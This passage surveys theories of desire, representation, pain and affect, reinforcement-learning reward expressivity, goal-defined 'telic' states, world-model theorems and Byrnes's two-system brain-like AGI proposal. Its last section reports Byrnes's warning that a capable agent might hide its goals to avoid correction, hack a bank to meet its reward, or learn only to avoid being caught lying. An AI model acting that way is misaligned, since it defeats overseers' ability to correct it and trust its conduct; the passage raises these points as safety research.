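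Spinoza claimed in his *Ethics* (1677) that we judge things good because we already desire them, rather than desiring them because we judge them good. This fits appetites well. A cake looks better to a shopper before lunch than after, though she has learned nothing new about it. The claim also fits a rat that will not work harder for a food when hungry until it has eaten that food while hungry. The rat's desire changes because of the food's effect on it, apparently without any judgement that the food is good.

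Desires that people acquire by reasoning are harder to explain in this way. In Smith's example, a woman comes to believe that she would want to give money to poor countries if she were fully rational, and Smith thinks this belief tends to make her want to give. A follower of Spinoza can say that she already wanted to relieve suffering and has only found a way to do it. The dispute is therefore about whether reasoning can make people want something for its own sake, or only as a means to something they already want. Smith's example doesn't settle this, because most people who consider giving to the poor already care about them to some extent.

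### Desire as what makes something a reward

Timothy Schroeder explains desire in terms of learning rather than action or judgement. In his theory, a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. If Nora wants tea, representing herself as getting tea strengthens whatever led to it. Her pleasure in the tea and her trips to the kettle are normal effects of the desire, but she could have the desire without either.

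The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schroeder's view can seem strange, because it allows a creature to desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being able to do anything about the weather. Schroeder answers that ordinary ideas about desire may be wrong, as ordinary ideas about water were before chemistry, and that we should look to neuroscience to learn what desire is. He identifies desire with the work of the dopamine system. Carolyn Morillo had used the same system to argue that desires are episodes of pleasure, but the evidence that animals can like things without dopamine favours Schroeder's view.

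Newer evidence raises a different problem for Schroeder's theory. If dopamine also signals errors in predicting neutral cues, as Costa and colleagues found, then some of the learning it drives isn't about things the animal wants. Schroeder would need another way to pick out the learning that counts as reward-based.

Even if Schroeder is right, wanting something requires representing it, though the creature doesn't have to feel anything about it. His theory therefore separates goals from felt affect but not from cognition.

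### What makes a state a representation

Fred Dretske used reward learning to explain how an inner state becomes a representation. Suppose certain cells in a rat's brain fire whenever a tone sounds. At first their firing only varies with the tone, as a tree's rings vary with its age. Once pressing a lever during the tone brings food, learning connects these cells to pressing *because* they fire when the tone sounds. They now have the function of indicating the tone, so firing at the squeak of a door is an error.

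On this account, the food has to be rewarding before the cells can represent anything. Dretske holds that a creature's desires determine what rewards it, so a desire helps create the representation. This reverses the argument that cognition comes first, but only if the desire does not itself require a representation of food.

The dependence claim, that nothing is a representation except relative to some goal or need, generalises this idea. The reasoning behind it is roughly as follows:

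1. A representation can be wrong.
2. A state can be wrong only if there is some standard that it fails to meet.
3. Correlation alone does not supply the standard. Cells that fire at snakes and sometimes at sticks correlate perfectly with things that are either snakes or sticks, so by that measure they never make a mistake.
4. The standard comes from what the state is for, which depends on the needs it serves.

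Millikan bases the standard on natural selection as well as learning. In her theory, a thing's function is roughly whatever its predecessors did that explains why there are more of them. It may rarely perform that function. The eyeblink reflex usually protects the eye from nothing, but it has lasted because it occasionally keeps something out. According to *Varieties of Meaning*, a Metapsychology review of one of her books, she thinks Dretske was wrong that the purpose of the mechanisms that produce representations is to produce reliable signs. In her view, their purpose is to help the creature do something, and they produce reliable signs when they succeed in the normal way.

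A mouse that learns to distinguish leaf patterns without a reward is awkward for Dretske, because no reward has yet given its cells a function. On the strictest reading, the cells start to represent the patterns only when an experimenter pairs one pattern with a reward. Millikan can say that the cells represent the patterns from the start, because evolution gave the visual system the function of telling things apart, whatever the mouse later does with the information.

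Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment is an objection to both theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living man. The copy has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's account it has no functions and therefore no beliefs, even though it behaves just like the original. Millikan accepts this conclusion, but many philosophers regard it as a reason to base the standard on what a state does now rather than on its history.

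The dependence claim also supports only a limited conclusion about goals, because something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Individual representations don't each depend on a separate need, either. In Millikan's example, someone who believes there is an umbrella in the hall cupboard may use that belief to stay dry or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, and the belief is true or false in the same circumstances either way. Even if only creatures with needs could represent anything, they can represent things they have no use for.

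### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan thinks that representing an outcome and being moved towards it are not separate in the simplest cases, though those who argue that cognition comes first treat them as separate. For example, when a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call directs the chicks to come and eat, but it also describes a fact, since it serves its purpose only if there is food where the hen is. The chicks respond directly to the call and do not have to infer what to do from a belief that food is there and a desire for food.

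Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. She thinks they are more primitive than beliefs or desires, because a creature with separate representations of facts and goals must be able to combine them through practical inference, and neither is useful without the other. She expects evolution to have produced pushmi-pullyu representations first and separated them into beliefs and desires later, in which case neither goals nor cognition came first.

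Humans may still have such states. Millikan's best example is an intention. If Ann intends to be in Lisbon on Friday, the intention moves her to go, and she also treats her being there as a fact when she declines an invitation to dinner in Paris that night.

Many animals seem to use representations more advanced than the hen's call. A rat that explores an empty maze stores information it has no immediate use for, an ability Millikan regards as advanced. Danón, in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, distinguishes pure two-way states from more complex ones that let an animal respond more flexibly, so there may be many intermediate stages between a chick's response and a traveller's plan.

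Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations both describe and direct, Millikan's account of content implies that all representations do. Representations that do both would then not be a special primitive kind, a conclusion Millikan does not want. She can reply that the belief about the umbrella helps to guide countless actions but does not direct any one of them. This distinction seems reasonable, but it makes the difference between a belief and a two-way state depend on how many uses the state has, which is a matter of degree.

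### Pains as commands

Colin Klein argues that some states direct a creature without describing anything. In Klein's *Imperativism* (2015), a pain is a command from the body with the form "Keep B from E (with priority P)!", where B is a body part, E is a kind of action and P is the urgency. The pain of a sprained ankle, for example, is a command to keep weight off the ankle. Like any command, it can be obeyed or disobeyed but is neither true nor false. Klein compares pain in a missing limb to the order "Close the door!" in a room without a door, which is misleading but not false.

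*Imperative Transparency* (Martínez, 2021) may make the best philosophical case for valence without representation. It reserves "representation" for states that can be correct or incorrect, and argues that the painfulness of pain comes from commands to prevent or repair bodily damage. A creature that only obeyed such commands would avoid harm without any beliefs about it.

However, Millikan's reasoning about the hen's call seems to apply to the ankle too. Pain usually protects an ankle only if something is wrong with it, so the pain appears to describe damage as well as direct the person to rest. Klein accepts that commands presuppose facts but denies that they state them. It is unclear what would settle whether a pain states that the ankle is damaged or only presupposes it, since the person limps either way.

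People also take painkillers, which stop the command without protecting the body. Martínez replies that pains can be like spam, repeating a command that the person has already dealt with or cannot carry out. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward object that people often try to get rid of a pain before doing anything about its cause. They think that an unpleasant experience commands "Less of me!" Martínez doubts that such a command could have evolved except through its benefits to the body, in which case it would be about the body.

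In *On Valence*, Carruthers argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature, and he rejects the view that it is a command such as "less of this". If the pleasant taste of saccharin represents nutritional value, for example, it is inaccurate, because saccharin has none. On this view, valence is a form of representation, so it could not have evolved before representation did. The bacterium's attraction to sugar would then have to be called something other than valence or count as a very simple representation of value.

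### Affect as the result of a goal

Moors has developed the most detailed modern version of the view that affect depends on goals. *Response Evaluation Theories* (Moors, 2022) describes a cycle that begins when a person detects a mismatch between a situation and something she wants. This gives her a second goal, to remove the mismatch, which she can do by changing what she wants, reinterpreting the situation, or acting. If she decides to act, she chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning its chance of success multiplied by the value of the goal. The same steps produce feelings. Relief at catching a train, for example, arises when boarding removes the mismatch between being on the platform and wanting to be on the train.

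Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, worked with Moors to turn the theory into equations. For an agent with one goal that knows what situation it is in, they reduce to:

A_D = v if D = 0, and −v × D if D > 0

A_R = the highest p × v among the available actions

A = A_D + A_R

Here D is the distance from the goal, v is the goal's value and p is the chance that an action will lead to the goal. A_D is the affect that comes from comparing the situation with the goal, A_R is the affect that comes from having something to do about it, and A is the total affect.

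In one simulation an agent walks along a corridor towards a goal at the far end. Each step has a 90 per cent chance of taking it forward and a 10 per cent chance of dropping it into a trap. With a goal value of 1 and five steps to go, the equations give:

| Situation | Distance (D) | Chance of success (p) | A_D | A_R | Total affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0.59 | −5 | 0.59 | −4.41 |
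| Three steps left | 3 | 0.73 | −3 | 0.73 | −2.27 |
| One step left | 1 | 0.90 | −1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Goal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Trap | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 | −8.00 |

The agent's affect rises as it approaches the goal, both because the distance shrinks and because success becomes more likely. Affect drops sharply if the agent falls into the trap, which is further from the goal than the starting point is. This happens without a separate mechanism for anticipation or disappointment.

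The affect values themselves mean little. An agent one step from success, with a 90 per cent chance of getting there, still has slightly negative affect, mainly because the simulation measures distance in whole steps and the chance of success can never exceed 1. Hilpert and colleagues chose the simplest formulas because Moors's theory does not specify any. Their agent does not learn, and they have not yet compared its affect with people's reports. So the simulation shows that the theory is precise enough to test, but it is not evidence that human feelings arise this way.

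Some feelings fit the theory less easily. People who know that flying is safe may still be terrified on a plane, and somebody in danger may freeze instead of choosing the best action. Moors defends her theory against objections of both kinds in a 2026 reply. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* (2025) accepts that emotions involve decisions but argues that the theory has trouble with some positive emotions and with extreme ones. Simple pleasures can be a problem too, as when a woman enjoys the smell of coffee from a doorway although she was not looking for coffee or anything else. Moors could say the smell met a goal the woman did not know she had, but if we infer the goal only from the pleasure, the theory becomes as hard to test as Lazarus's unconscious appraisals.

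### Whether goals and valence explain each other in a circle

In Moors's theory, an event is good or bad for a person because of her goals, but a goal is the representation of a *valued* outcome. The researchers set this value, v, to 1 in their equations without explaining where it comes from. If an outcome has value because it brings pleasure or relieves a need, then valence and goals each depend on the other.

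Imperative accounts of pain can be circular in a similar way. In another post called *Imperativism*, Klein recalls that after an injection before surgery he no longer cared about his injury or the operation. He concludes that pain matters to us because we care about our bodies. If caring about one's body is having a goal, then the badness of pain depends on a goal. But pain is also one way a child learns to look after her body.

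*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation (2026)* describes a computer model that avoids the circle with two levels of goals. The system has a fixed high-level goal, and its emotional state changes the priorities of its lower goals according to the situation. Emotions therefore depend on one goal and regulate others. This is consistent, but the model takes the high-level goal as given and doesn't explain where it comes from.

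The distinction between goal-like behaviour and represented goals suggests where value first comes from in living things. Young rats have to learn to seek water, but their bodies already regulate it, so water is good for a rat before finding it is one of the rat's goals. Once drinking has taught the rat to seek water, water can become a represented goal, provided the rat can represent it as an outcome. An empty spout may then disappoint the rat because it has that goal. This account isn't circular, because each step depends on an earlier one.

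This account uses "valence" for both a bodily process that needs no feeling and a disappointment that may be felt. One objection is that these are different things, but the account only requires the bodily process to help cause the later goal, not to resemble disappointment. A theory of feeling would still have to explain why either is felt.

A second objection is that valence and goal-like behaviour are almost the same thing in the simplest creatures. Sugar has positive valence for a bacterium because the bacterium approaches it, so the valence cannot also explain the approach. That is right, but neither has to explain the other, because receptors and natural selection explain both.

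Many human goals aren't obviously connected to a bodily need. A man may want a hockey team to win for its own sake, though he was not born wanting it. Perhaps he enjoyed going to games with his father and gradually came to take pleasure in the team itself. If Smith is right that reasoning can also create such desires, some goals begin with a belief instead. Both explanations are compatible with the account of the thirsty rat, which concerns only how an animal could get its first goals. Moors can accept that account too, since she claims only that *most* behaviour and feelings arise from goal-directed cycles.

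## Formal models in which goals determine states

The equations for Moors's theory take the value of a goal as given. Most models in reinforcement learning also leave value to the designer, who first lists the states a learner can be in and then assigns rewards to them. In chess, the states might record where the pieces are, whose turn it is and whether the kings and rooks have moved. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, point out that the reward depends on the state, but the states can be described without mentioning reward. This is the cognition-first view in mathematical form, since the learner represents how things are before anything evaluates them.

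Amir and colleagues trace the practice of defining states before goals partly to physics. An engineer describes a pendulum by its angle and speed because these are enough to predict its motion, so even this description depends on a goal, which is prediction. Animals and people have many other goals. Someone crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to notice which cars are taxis and whether they are free. A model that starts with the goal would derive these distinctions from what the person is trying to do.

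### What a reward can express

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Many researchers accept it and so see no need for a separate notion of a goal. Most algorithms also assume that the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the learner's latest experience.

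*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. In the paper, a designer has a task in mind and sets a reward for an agent to maximise. In one version, the task is a list of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if these policies earn more than all the others. No reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, if the agent's state records only its position.

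Another of their examples has the same structure. A robot passes through a hall and then a kitchen, turning the light on or off in each. Alice wants it to leave exactly one light on. The robot's state records only which room it is in. Alice awards *a* points for turning the hall light on and *b* for turning it off, and *c* and *d* for the same actions in the kitchen.

| Hall | Kitchen | Acceptable | Total reward |
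|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Yes | a + d |
| Off | On | Yes | b + c |
| On | On | No | a + c |
| Off | Off | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable policies earn more than the unacceptable ones. Alice can solve the problem by changing the robot's state in the kitchen to include whether the hall light is on, then rewarding it for doing the opposite there. The task then determines what the states must include, which reverses the usual order.

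Abel and colleagues also randomly generated lists of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the lists. Random lists are a poor guide to the tasks people want done, so this result does not show how often Markov rewards fail in practice.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

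Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

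- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if it ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

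An agent that meets these conditions has a utility u for every history. The increase in utility at each step can then serve as the reward, although calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same event t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their utility by a fixed number γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a longer history then follows from that of a shorter one, h:

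u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The task with the lights violates the fifth condition. Alice prefers the robot to turn the kitchen light off if the hall light is on, and prefers the opposite if the hall light is off. The condition allows an earlier event to shrink a preference between later ones, but not to reverse it.

Even a reward based on the whole history cannot express goals that break the other conditions. For example, someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy and yet not be indifferent between them, which violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals of this kind.

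A goal that includes a limit can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. Suppose a taxi has to earn as much as it can while keeping its average energy use within an allowance. Route A earns £10 and uses exactly the allowance. Route B earns £20 but uses one unit more than the allowance, so A is better. Route C earns nothing and uses one unit less than the allowance. Suppose a coin toss then decides each day whether the taxi takes route C or the route it has chosen. Choosing B keeps average energy use within the allowance and earns an average of £10 a day, against £5 for A. B is now better, so mixing both options with C has reversed the preference.

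Even when a reward expresses a goal, it is only one way of writing that goal down. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that different reward functions can express the same preferences. They treat the preferences as the meaning and the numbers as the notation. This leaves open whether a theory of learning should start with the notation or the preferences.

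### Telic states

Amir and colleagues start with the preferences. They borrow the definition of a goal from Bowling and colleagues and use it to define states, without assuming a reward. The definitions in their appendix build on one another:

- An experience h is a finite sequence of observations and actions, o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ.
- An experience distribution gives the probability of each possible experience. In a fixed environment, every policy produces one.
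- A goal g ranks these distributions. A ≽ B means that A is at least as desirable as B. If B ≽ A is also true, the goal treats them as equal, written A ~ B.
- A telic state, from the Greek *telos* or end, is a class of distributions that the goal treats as equal.

The whole state representation is S_g = Δ(H)/~, where Δ(H) is the set of all experience distributions and the slash means grouping them into equivalence classes under ~. A simple kind of goal ranks distributions by how likely they are to produce an experience with some desired feature, such as reaching the exit of a maze.

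The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that only particular things are real and that people group them under a concept because they serve the same purpose. A thirsty person may class several different objects as cups because she could drink from any of them. This goes further than James's claim that interest determines which things a creature notices, because here a purpose also determines which things count as the same.

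Amir and colleagues illustrate telic states with six routes from a person's home to a park, some of which pass her favourite café. To add numbers, suppose that only routes 1 and 2 pass it. She might choose a route in any of these ways:

| How she chooses | Chance of reaching the park | Chance of passing the café |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls a die | 1 | 1/3 |
| Takes route 1 a third of the time, otherwise route 6 | 1 | 1/3 |
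| Always takes route 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always takes route 2 | 1 | 1 |

If she only wants to reach the park, all four ways of choosing a route belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee, they divide into three states, with rolling a die and mixing routes 1 and 6 still sharing one, although they often take her down different streets.

A real walker could not tell a 30 per cent chance from a 31 per cent chance, so Amir and colleagues let an agent treat distributions as equal if their chances differ by no more than a threshold, ε. But this rule does not sort distributions into separate classes. With a threshold of 0.1, a chance of 0.30 counts as equal to 0.38, and 0.38 to 0.46, but 0.30 does not count as equal to 0.46. Grouping chances into fixed bands avoids the problem, and Amir and colleagues do this in one of their worked examples.

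Their learning rule has the agent change its policy to get closer to a desirable telic state. They measure the distance as

R = the smallest D(P‖P_π) for any P in the telic state

Here P_π is the distribution that the present policy produces, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For the walker who rolls a die, the nearest distribution that always passes the café uses routes 1 and 2 equally, and the distance is ln 3, or about 1.10. If she learns to take those routes two-thirds of the time, the distance falls to about 0.41. The distance also shows how unlikely her present policy is to produce the desired result by chance. Three walks chosen by die will all pass the café with probability e^(−3 × 1.10), or 1 in 27. For a walker who always takes route 3, the distance is infinite, and she has to try other routes before the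 rule can help her.

Alice could also express this goal as a reward by giving the walker one point for arriving at the park with coffee, as long as the walker's state recorded whether she had bought any. The telic approach has a clearer advantage for goals that rewards cannot express, and it also explains why the state should record the coffee.

### Rats choosing between two wells

In an earlier analysis, *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) applied the theory to the behaviour of rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into a left or right well for sugar solution. One odour meant that the solution was in the left well, another that it was in the right, and a third that the rat could choose either. One well gave a larger amount or a shorter wait than the other, and this changed from time to time without warning.

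The researchers assumed that a rat's goal gave each sequence of trials a score:

g(h) = β₁(large − small) + β₂(short − long) + β₃(right − left)

The words stand for the numbers of large and small amounts, short and long waits, and right and left pokes. The weights β show how much each difference matters, and their squares must sum to 1. Two sequences of the same length with equal scores belong to the same telic state. For example, if a rat's weights were 0.6 for amount, 0.8 for waiting and 0 for side, four extra large amounts would be worth the same as three extra short waits.

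For each rat, the researchers found the weights that gave its actual experiences the highest average score per trial. They did the same for simulated rats that were given the same odours but chose left or right at random. The real rats had significantly higher weights than the simulated rats for larger amounts and shorter waits, but not for either side.

These results show that the rats' choices favoured more sugar sooner, which most theories would predict. They do not show that the rats treated sequences with equal scores as the same situation, because the researchers chose the features and built that equality into the formula. An ordinary reward would also fit the data, since the score adds up points for separate events. Amir and colleagues (2025) predict that brain activity at higher levels of processing should become more alike for different sequences that serve the same goal. This could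 provide a stronger test, in which an experimenter changes an animal's goal and sees whether different sequences now produce similar activity.

### What a change of goal requires

The main objection to telic states is that goals change. The walker who only wants to reach the park has no need to distinguish the six routes. If she wants coffee one morning, she cannot use her single telic state to choose a route. She needs some other record of what is on each street, like the one rats seem to have made of a maze before it contained food.

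Amir and colleagues assume that such a record exists. In their theory, the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, and they set aside how it acquires or updates that model. The agent also starts with a set of possible observations and actions. In the 2023 paper, they accept that this replaces the need to explain states with a need to explain perception and movement, although they think goals may shape those too. The theory therefore describes how goals could group what an agent can already perceive and predict, but it does not show that an agent could have goals before representing anything.

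Their own example of a shifting goal depends on this model. A simulated agent takes 30 random steps along a line. Its goal is to finish in a region centred on 2 and avoid one centred on −2. Its policy sets the average length and the spread of its steps, and it can change the policy only by a limited amount at a time. When the centre of the good region moves to 2.5, the agent can no longer reach the corresponding telic state in one change of policy. An algorithm then adds an intermediate telic state, which the agent reaches first. Being able to add states is an advantage over having a fixed set, but the algorithm can find the intermediate state only because it can calculate where each policy is likely to take the agent.

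A store of successful behaviours cannot replace such a model. Abel and Ho describe a rat that knows the best route for collecting a large cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the large cheese and a small pink one. If it wants all three, averaging the two routes could take it straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route from what it knows about the maze.

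### Why an agent with many goals needs a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that counts against this view for agents with a wide enough range of goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate, for every state s and action a, of the probability P that a given state s′ comes next. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

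- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions, observes the state fully, and does not choose at random.
- It can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, as well as goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
- Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

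Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then estimate every P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the formula gives these limits:

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 10,001 | 0.5 | 0.009 |

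An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The agent must press it ten times, but first it moves left to bet that the door will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. When k is 6, a perfect agent moves right, because the chance of more than six openings is 0.65. When k is 7, it moves left, because the chance of at most seven is 0.62. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. Less reliable agents may switch at a slightly wrong value of k, so the estimate has some error. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

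The result does not apply to an agent that only pursues goals it must achieve with its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that observing such an agent, even a perfect one, does not usefully narrow the range of possible probabilities. Agents with longer goals can also remain ignorant of rare events.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to environments they can only partly observe. He also showed that competence at a narrower range of goals is enough. These extensions matter for animals, which rarely see their whole surroundings and do not always behave the same way in the same situation.

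An agent "contains" a model only in the sense that its behaviour determines one. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would qualify, even though no entry has to represent the probability that the door opens. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence of representation than the salt experiment, in which rats had to know which lever went with salt. The theorem also does not establish whether the model or the goals came first. An agent might have learned everything it knows about the door by practising tasks that required the door to be open.

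### When goal-relative states are enough

The theorem also assumes that the states are given, because its goals consist of reaching particular states or taking particular actions in them. A world model can leave out whatever does not matter to the agent's goals. For example, an agent that is competent only at goals involving food need not model the pattern on the walls, unless the pattern helps to predict where the food is.

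Goal-relative states are enough for an agent with one lasting goal, provided that they keep every distinction that affects how well it can achieve the goal. The robot that must leave one light on, for example, has to remember the hall light while it is in the kitchen. Such states can even be better than more detailed ones, because the agent has less to learn and calculate. Abel and Ho describe someone planning a drive through a familiar town. She can leave the bicycle paths out of her plan because no car can use them, and her route will be just as good. But she still knows where the paths are and can use them when she next goes cycling, so her simplified plan is based on more detailed knowledge of the town.

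An agent with several known goals can keep every distinction that any of them requires, but this becomes harder as the goals multiply. Three yes-or-no features, such as passing a café, passing a chemist and passing a bank, can divide routes into eight groups, and twenty can divide them into more than a million. At some point it is easier to remember the streets and work out the groups as needed.

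If an agent cannot foresee its goals, it has to record things before it knows whether they matter. Robinson and Berridge's rats had learned which lever signalled salt before they first needed any, and Zhong's unrewarded mice learned to distinguish leaf patterns they had no use for.

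## Building pleasure, pain and interest into AI systems

An AI system that has only learned to predict still needs a reason to act, much as a mouse that can tell two leaf patterns apart needs a reason to respond to either. Designers could write a goal into the system, but nobody knows how to express most of what people care about as code. Another proposal is to build in some fixed sources of pleasure, pain and interest, as evolution did in animals, and let particular goals form through experience.

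### A learner and a fixed judge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has developed this idea in a series of essays that he began in 2022 and revised in January 2026. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, including the cortex. It produces useless outputs at first and improves with experience. The steering system is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come from the genes. It runs rules such as "when I'm cold, get goosebumps" and supplies the reward that trains the learning system. Two similar learning systems can therefore turn out very differently if their rewards differ. A squirrel's steering system might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward high status.

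The steering system has no direct access to what the learning system has learned. For example, a mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. Its visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but its genes cannot connect the right cells to an escape circuit, because they cannot specify in advance which cells those will be. The mouse therefore has a second, cruder detector in its brainstem. The steering system also has no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce, so any theory that it makes us care about them has to explain how information about them reaches it.

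Many researchers reject this account of the cortex. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) lists most evolutionary psychologists among the opponents, including Steven Pinker, who thinks evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. If Pinker is right, engineers could still build a machine in two parts, but human beings would be weaker evidence that such a machine could end up with values like ours.

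### Valence as a signal that keeps or discards a thought

Byrnes uses "valence" more narrowly than most psychologists. In the introduction to his *Valence series* (2023), it means a single brain signal of how good or bad a person's current thought is. If someone thinks of opening the window and the signal is positive, the thought stays and may lead her to get up. If the signal is negative, her brain drops the thought and tries another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to the runs and tumbles of a bacterium. He guesses that the signal evolved from a similar one in our wormlike ancestors 600 million years ago.

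Valence is distinct from pleasure. Someone who is cold may go upstairs for a sweater without enjoying the climb, because the thought that motivates her includes the sweater. In reinforcement learning terms, valence is partly a reward, since innate circuits make it negative when something hurts, and partly a value function, since a plan can have positive valence because of what it will lead to.

Byrnes says it should seem almost a tautology that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. That makes the theory hard to test from behaviour, because anything a person does counts as proof that the valence was positive. The theory could still be wrong that a single signal determines whether people act on a thought, and Byrnes accepts that a critic might deny that this signal exists.

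### From a bite of cake to an order at the bakery

Byrnes illustrates the model with his own desire for prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake.

1. Before he tries the cake, his cortex has learned what cakes, forks and bakeries are by predicting what he will see, hear and feel. This does not depend on reward.
2. He takes a bite. Signals from his tongue go to the cortex and also to the brainstem, where innate circuits respond with saliva, hormones and strongly positive valence.
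3. His brain had predicted a milder response. Byrnes proposes that it contains perhaps hundreds of learned predictors, each of which takes the current thought as input and predicts one innate response, such as salivation or valence. The steering system sends these predictors a correction.
4. The predictors adjust, and the thought of eating this cake now has strongly positive valence.
5. When the cake next comes to mind, he starts to think about how to get one, and eventually orders it.

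An innate reaction to a taste has become a desire for something the steering system has no concept of. Before tasting the cake, Byrnes believed he would like it, but this belief did not produce the same gut reaction as a bite. This resembles incentive learning in Balleine's rats.

The fifth step needs more explanation, because imagining cake does not provide any. Byrnes thinks that people learn early in life that idle thoughts often lead to plans, plans to decisions, and decisions to the thing itself. Suppose that eating the cake has a value of 1 and that each stage leads to the next half the time. A decision to order is then worth 0.5, a workable plan 0.25 and an idle thought 0.125. Moving to the next stage raises the valence, so the brain replaces the old thought with the new one.

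One objection is that if valence depended on how strongly a thought involved cake, people would fantasise about cake and never go out to buy it. Vividly imagining a mouthful brings cake to mind much more strongly than looking up a cash machine on the way to the shop. Byrnes replies that some signal in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since we can tell them apart, and that the predictors learn to use it. In 2026 he revised his account to leave open what this signal is. The reply is plausible, but the model still lacks a mechanism for telling plans from fantasies.

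In this model, a person represents a cake before wanting it, but the desire comes from a drive that existed before the representation. The model conflicts with the strong selection claim because the cortex in the model learns a great deal by prediction alone, but every goal still depends on built-in valence.

### Choosing what to reward

An engineer who copies this design has to decide what goes in the steering system. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes illustrates how much this choice matters with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. It gets a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two numbers are swapped, the same program learns to lose expertly. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it.

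Older research supports Byrnes's complaint. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that experts usually adjust such functions by hand until the agent does well. Byrnes accepts that this works today, but he argues that it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, for example by hiding its goals.

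He expects developers to build in whatever intelligence requires and then add the obvious drive for the job, such as increasing a bank balance. This would work until the agent became capable enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. He thinks kindness would not appear by itself, because intelligence doesn't need it. His evidence is that some sociopaths understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it and can carry out elaborate plans, but do not care about being ethical.

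In the 2026 version of the series, he added reward design to the research programmes he recommends and gave it four stars out of five. In one of his examples of why the problem is hard, a designer wants to punish an agent for lying. The reward function can respond only to lies that it detects, so in practice it punishes the agent for getting caught.

### Fixed costs and measured consequences

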